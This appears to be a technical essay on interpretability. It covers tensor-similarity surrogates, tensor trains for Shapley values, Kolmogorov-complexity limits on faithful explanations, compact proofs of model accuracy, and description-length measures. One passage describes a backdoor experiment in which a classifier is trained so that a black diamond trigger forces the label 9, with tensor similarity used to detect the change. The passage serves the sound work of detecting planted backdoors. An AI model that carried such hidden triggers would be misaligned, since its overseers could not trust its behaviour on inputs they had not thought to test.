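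The calculation goes through both networks one layer at a time and keeps a table G of how similar each value in one network is to each value in the other. For the inputs, G is the identity matrix. Suppose that one hidden unit multiplies the weighted sums given by vectors l and r, and a unit in the other network uses l′ and r′. Their similarity, before scaling, is

(l·G·l′)(r·G·r′) + (l·G·r′)(r·G·l′).

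The output weights then combine these numbers into the table for the next layer. The second term is needed because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If one network computes x₁·x₂ and the other x₂·x₁, comparing their weight vectors in order gives a similarity of 0, but this formula gives 1 after scaling. Normally distributed inputs also require terms that pair inputs within the same network.

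With several layers, the method can miss that two functions are identical. If one network multiplies x₁x₂ by x₃x₄ and another multiplies x₁x₃ by x₂x₄, both compute x₁x₂x₃x₄. But their first layers have no product in common, so every entry of G is zero after that layer, and so is the final similarity. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that treating all the inputs as interchangeable would destroy the tree, so their layer-by-layer algorithm reorders inputs only in ways that preserve the tree. In a deep network, a similarity of 1 still proves that the functions match up to scale, but a low similarity doesn't prove that they differ.

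### What tensor similarity detects

The most relevant experiment for surrogates involves a flaw that ordinary test images don't reveal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network on photographs of house numbers, then continued training with some images that had a small black diamond in one corner and the label 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images was 81%.

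They compared saved versions of the network from before and after this change. The table shows how much more similar versions from the same period were than versions from different periods. A higher number means a clearer sign of the change.

| What the measure compares | Difference between periods |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensors | 0.24 |
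| Tensors, for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Fidelity measured on clean images would have missed most of the change. Testing on images that contain the diamond reveals the change best, but requires already knowing about the diamond. Tensor similarity can be computed without images, but it needs an earlier version for comparison and detects that something changed without identifying what.

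In other experiments, all on small models, the measure tracked changes in one network as it forgot and relearned the digit 9, and in another as it learned addition modulo 113. It also separated stages in the training of a language model with two attention layers and 2.9 million weights. Those stages were mostly indistinct in comparisons of outputs or individual weights.

Real inputs are not normally distributed. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much this matters, using small networks that had to find the second-highest of four numbers. They compared tensor similarity with output similarity on nine input distributions. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight of them but fell to 0.61 for the ninth, where one of the four numbers was always −10, because many of the weights then had no effect on the answer. Images and text have many such constraints, so the ninth distribution may be more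 typical of practical data than the other eight.

### The cost of a tensor language model

These exact calculations don't work for most current language models, which use other activations and softmax attention. A researcher could train a tensor network instead, or distill an existing model into one, if the performance loss were small enough.

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) tested the first option with four language models of about 500 million weights. He replaced the usual MLPs with bilinear layers, and replaced softmax attention with the product of two simpler attention patterns. The bilinear MLPs made almost no difference. With both changes, the model needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss.

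That comparison favours the tensor model in one respect, since its attention layers gave it 10% more weights. Riggs also excluded speed from the comparison, although softmax attention ran much faster because it had specialized software. He estimates that tensor attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. Much smaller tensor models did considerably worse, but he suspects that the training settings favoured softmax attention at that size.

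The trained models still contained some normalization that isn't part of a tensor network, so the exact algebra doesn't cover them completely. Nobody has shown that the penalty stays small at the scale of the strongest models. Riggs suggests that tensor networks could be useful as smaller models for particular tasks, including ones distilled from larger models. The distilled models would again be surrogates, so their fidelity would have to be measured.

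### Tensor trains fitted to a trained network

A tensor train, a product of matrices in which each input's value selects one matrix, can also serve as a surrogate for a trained network. For 32 inputs with two values each and matrices of width 10, it has 6,040 weights, whereas a table of all the outputs has 4.3 billion entries.

Such a chain has one step per input, but the width it needs depends on the order of the inputs. For the product of 16 pairs with δ = 1, a width of 2 is exact if partners are neighbours. If the inputs are reordered so that x₁ is paired with x₁₇, x₂ with x₁₈ and so on, the split between the first and second halves has 65,536 equal singular values, and a tensor train of width 1,000 has a loss of at least 98.5%.

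Once a good tensor train exists, averages are easy to compute from it. One such average is the Shapley value, a common measure of how much each input contributed to an output. It is the average change in output when one input becomes known, over all orders in which the inputs could become known. With 32 inputs, computing one Shapley value directly requires two outputs for each of the 2^31 sets of other inputs, one with the input known and one without, or 4.3 billion outputs in total.

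With a tensor train, one can replace the matrix for each of the other inputs with t times the matrix for its known value plus 1 − t times its average matrix. The product of the matrices is then the average output when each of the other inputs is known with probability t. The Shapley value is the chosen input's effect on this output, averaged over t from 0 to 1. The effect is a polynomial of degree at most 31 in t, so 16 well-chosen values of t give the exact average, using 32 evaluations in total. TN-SHAP, a method from 2025, likewise computes Shapley values from a tensor network fitted to a model. With either method, the values are exact for the surrogate, but their accuracy for the original model depends on how well the surrogate fits it.

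### Computable but not understood

Shapley values also show how an exact calculation can leave out the explanation. For the product of pairs with δ = 1, take the input whose values are all +1. The output is 65,536, the average output is 1, and by symmetry each of the 32 inputs has a Shapley value of about 2,048. But the function

1 + 2,048·(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₂)

has practically the same Shapley values at that input. One function checks whether pairs agree and the other adds up its inputs. The values can't distinguish them, however accurately a computer calculates them.

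Tensor similarity has the same limitation. It can establish that a surrogate matches its original, but it doesn't make either of them easier to read. A tree of small tensors is still hard to read if it has a billion entries in total.

Using an explanation to predict or control what a network does is a demanding test of understanding. Pearce and colleagues provide some evidence from such tests. They trained a bilinear network on a puzzle in which a classifier labels an image "true" if it resembles a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. One eigenvector stood out and showed the hidden target directly. Others had solved the puzzle for an ordinary network, but only with several methods, access to the data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to design patterns that, when added to images, made a digit classifier fail more often than scrambled versions of the patterns did.

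The evidence from larger models is more mixed. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found one path of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

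The researchers had also mislabelled some of these features at first. Looking only at examples of text, they thought that a feature that detects a 6 being added to a 9 detected any sum ending in 5. They could correct the mistake because two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible questions, few enough to check them all. An exhaustive check like this isn't possible for other features, such as those involved in refusing a request.

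Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A convincing explanation is therefore not enough, and they recommend testing each one against explicit alternatives.

Researchers could test a surrogate by giving it to some people, giving others only examples of the original network's behaviour, and asking both groups to predict the original's outputs on new inputs. Neither Ameisen and colleagues nor Pearce and colleagues report such an experiment.

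## A length limit on exact explanations of any form

The depth-separation theorems do not apply to surrogates that keep every layer of the original network, but these surrogates may still be subject to a limit on length. Some models contain so much information that no exact explanation of them can be short, whether it is a network, a tree, a program or English text. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves an inequality of this kind that does not involve depth.

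### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line loop prints it, so its complexity is low. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 strings of n bits can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

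The choice of programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, because a fixed-length interpreter written in one language can run programs written in another. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every string, so the concept is more useful in proofs than in measurements.

The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that if an explanation's complexity is lower than the original function's by more than a fixed constant, the two differ on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition, since otherwise the explanation's shorter program would also compute the original. The result is a version of reading (b), that every small copy has some error, with size measured in bits. It doesn't bound the average error.

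Rao also considers yes-or-no functions of n bits whose answers are all coin flips. His counting argument shows that any description of up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. For 20 input bits, an error below 25% therefore takes at least about 189,000 bits in any format. Rao claims the same for any description even slightly shorter than 2^n bits, which is too strong, because one can list 60% of the answers, guess "no" for the others and be wrong on only about 20%. The valid bound gives reading (c), that every small copy has error above a fixed constant, for functions with no pattern. A network that does well on new inputs must have found some pattern, so these functions are poor models of trained networks.

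### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

The inequality applies to models that assign probabilities to outputs, as language models do. Let Q(y|x) be the model's probability for output y after prompt x. Suzuki and Wang define perplexity as 1/Q(y|x) for the whole output, not as an average per token. The base-2 logarithm of this perplexity is roughly the number of bits needed to encode y using the model's probabilities. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x.

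An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed interpreter program can calculate the model's probability for any output from it, to any precision. Let ℓ be the explanation's length in bits. Averaged over prompts and their correct outputs,

E[−log₂ Q(y|x)] + E[ℓ + 2·log₂(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(y|x)] + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The explanation may be a different one for each prompt. One that covers all prompts must be at least as long, up to a constant.

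The proof describes a way to send the correct output y to a receiver who already has the prompt. The sender transmits the explanation, which the receiver uses to calculate the model's probabilities and build a code that gives more likely outputs shorter code words. The sender then transmits the code word for y, which has at most −log₂ Q(y|x) + 4 bits. Together, the two messages act as a program that outputs y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. The term 2·log₂(ℓ + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

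Suppose a model answers a million questions, each asking for the serial number of a different object, and each serial number is a random string of 100 bits. We can get a limit for the whole model by treating the million questions as one prompt and the list of answers as its correct output. The complexity of that list is about 100 million bits. The table leaves out the constant, and also the logarithmic term, which is only about 50 bits.

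| Model's probability for each correct answer | Log perplexity of the whole list | Minimum length of an exact explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 100 million bits |
| 2^−10 (about one in a thousand) | 10 million bits | 90 million bits |
| 2^−50 | 50 million bits | 50 million bits |
| 2^−100 (a blind guess) | 100 million bits | No limit |

Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading English day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year, so 100 million bits would take nine days. Remembering them would be harder, since the record for memorizing pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits.

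A surrogate is also a model, so the inequality applies to it too. If its full description has a million bits, its log perplexity on the list is at least about 99 million bits. It can store only about 10,000 of the serial numbers, or 1%, so it gets almost all the others wrong. But if only 1% of the questions people ask are about serial numbers, and a short rule answers the rest, a short copy can agree with the original on 99% of questions, although an exact explanation still needs 100 million bits. The length of an exact explanation therefore doesn't determine the loss of a short one.

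The inequality requires a long explanation only if the model has learned a lot of information about the answers that neither the prompt nor any short program supplies. Unpredictable outputs alone aren't enough. If the correct answer is a fresh coin flip every time, its complexity is high, but so is the log perplexity of even the best model, and the two cancel.

Nobody can calculate how much of this ordinary language or images contain, because the complexity term is uncomputable. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that they contain a great deal, and point out that computers generated text poorly until models became large. They conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. If their hypothesis is right, this conclusion holds for explanations short enough to read. Short explanations of part of a model's behaviour would still be possible, and Suzuki and Wang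 recommend them. They leave limits on approximately faithful explanations to future work.

Shortness serves here as a necessary condition for readability. A long but regular explanation does not get around the limit, because it would have a short equivalent. A short explanation can still be unreadable. For example, a few lines of code can produce outputs that nobody can predict without running the code.

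### Bits and neurons

Depth-separation theorems concern the number of neurons in a network of a fixed form, whereas the inequality concerns the number of bits in a description in any language. The product of pairs and the sawtooth both need huge shallow networks of the forms in those theorems, but each has a short description. A program for the sawtooth with 20 nested tents needs only the formula for the tent and the number 20.

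A function can also need a long description but only a few hidden units. For example, a weighted sum s of a million inputs, where each weight is a random 16-bit number, takes about 16 million bits to describe in any language. A network with one hidden layer needs only two hidden units to compute it, because s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).

A wide shallow copy of a small deep network can also be described in few bits. The deep product-pooling network for 32 patches has 250 weights, which take up 8,000 bits at 32 bits each. A short program can generate the shallow copy's millions of weights from these by multiplying out the brackets in the deep network's formula. The exponential width therefore comes from the form of the copy, not from extra information in the function.

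### Proving that a short rule is faithful

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured a different trade-off, between the length of a proof and the accuracy it guarantees. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The four-word rule "give the largest number" is therefore a surrogate with an average fidelity of 99.92%.

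The researchers then looked for proofs that take little computation and use a model's weights to set a lower limit on its accuracy. Each proof relies on a calculation whose result cannot exceed the true accuracy, and they approximated the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that calculation.

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
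| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst case within groups of similar inputs | 2^21 (2.1 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of sums | 2^21 (2.1 million) | 34.9% |

The second method works because, in these models, correct answers on certain inputs with at most three different numbers imply correct answers on all other inputs. The shorter proofs also use knowledge of how the models work. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The main matrix of attention scores is almost rank 1, since its largest singular value is about 620 times the next, and some proofs keep only the rank-1 part. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was usually better for models whose matrix was closer to rank 1.

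The four-word rule has the same fidelity in every row. The percentages fall only because the guarantee gets weaker. Testing the models on 10,000 random inputs would also estimate the fidelity to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but wouldn't prove it.

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was the accumulation of small errors. The matrix of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and replacing that product with its rank-1 part introduces little error. But if a proof approximates each factor separately and uses the worst case for how the errors combine, its error bound is orders of magnitude above the true error, and the accuracy guarantee becomes worthless. To illustrate, 10,000 errors of equal size and random sign typically add up to about 100 times one error, but the worst case is 10,000 times.

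Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small in a neural network. They suggest that arguments about typical errors might replace worst-case proofs. Their models have one layer, and a deeper model would have more places for errors to combine.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to MLPs and treats better compression as better understanding. Checking an MLP on every input takes work proportional to the number of weights times the number of inputs. The goal is a bound that can be computed with work proportional to their sum. With 50,000 weights and 10,000 inputs, that would mean about 60,000 steps instead of 500 million.

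### Choosing the questions

A completely faithful explanation must contain enough information to answer every question about a model's output probabilities, but a rejected loan applicant may have only one or two questions. Méloux and colleagues propose judging a surrogate by a stated set of questions, weighted by importance. Researchers must also state which surrogates they allow and how they measure the error in an answer. The surrogate's loss is its average error over the questions.

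In the depth-separation theorems, every question is about the output on some input, the surrogates must be shallow networks, and the error is usually the squared difference. Méloux and colleagues also allow questions about interventions, such as what the network would output if someone set one of its units to a certain value.

They give an example in which this changes the best surrogate. A network receives one bit, X. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A surrogate that contains only A or only B always gives the right output. Simplicity gives no reason to prefer either surrogate, because A and B have identical roles in the network.

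Suppose half the questions are about the ordinary output, a quarter are about the output with A forced to 1, and a quarter are about the output with B forced to 1. If X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each one-unit surrogate is wrong 12.5% of the time, because changes to the missing unit don't affect its output. The surrogate with both units makes no errors.

Dropping questions can make an imperfect surrogate perfect, though adding them never can, so a researcher could pick questions that make a favoured explanation look better. Méloux and colleagues accept that their framework can't prevent this, and ask researchers to report their choices, the remaining error and its uncertainty. If several surrogates fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

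### Measuring explanations by description length

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) measure both the complexity and the errors of an explanation in bits. The total length of a description of a model's behaviour is the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections that would make it exact. The proof of Suzuki and Wang's inequality also uses a two-part message.

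For example, suppose a network gives yes-or-no answers to a million inputs. One surrogate takes 5,000 bits to describe and is wrong on 10% of them. Listing its errors efficiently takes about 469,000 more bits. Another surrogate takes 100,000 bits to describe and is wrong on 1%, and listing its errors takes about 81,000 more bits. The second has the lower total, 181,000 bits against 474,000, but its description is 20 times as long for a person to read.

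Gauderis and colleagues therefore look for the shortest explanation whose error stays below a threshold that the user chooses, rather than minimizing the total. Its length is N(ε) with size measured in bits. If the error limit is 10%, the first surrogate is better, but if it is 1%, only the second qualifies. The explanation must also reproduce each part of the model that it covers, not only the final output. These parts need not be the model's layers, since Gauderis and colleagues regard depth as an implementation choice.

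The length of the explanation is hard to measure directly, so Gauderis and colleagues prove an upper bound on it. The bound is the length of a description of the model's parts and their connections, plus the length of a description relating those parts to human concepts. They concentrate on the first description, because the second depends on the reader. Compressing a model can shorten the first but lengthen the second, for instance by replacing recognizable parts with simpler, unfamiliar ones. They expect both to get shorter together in most cases, because they conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable model.
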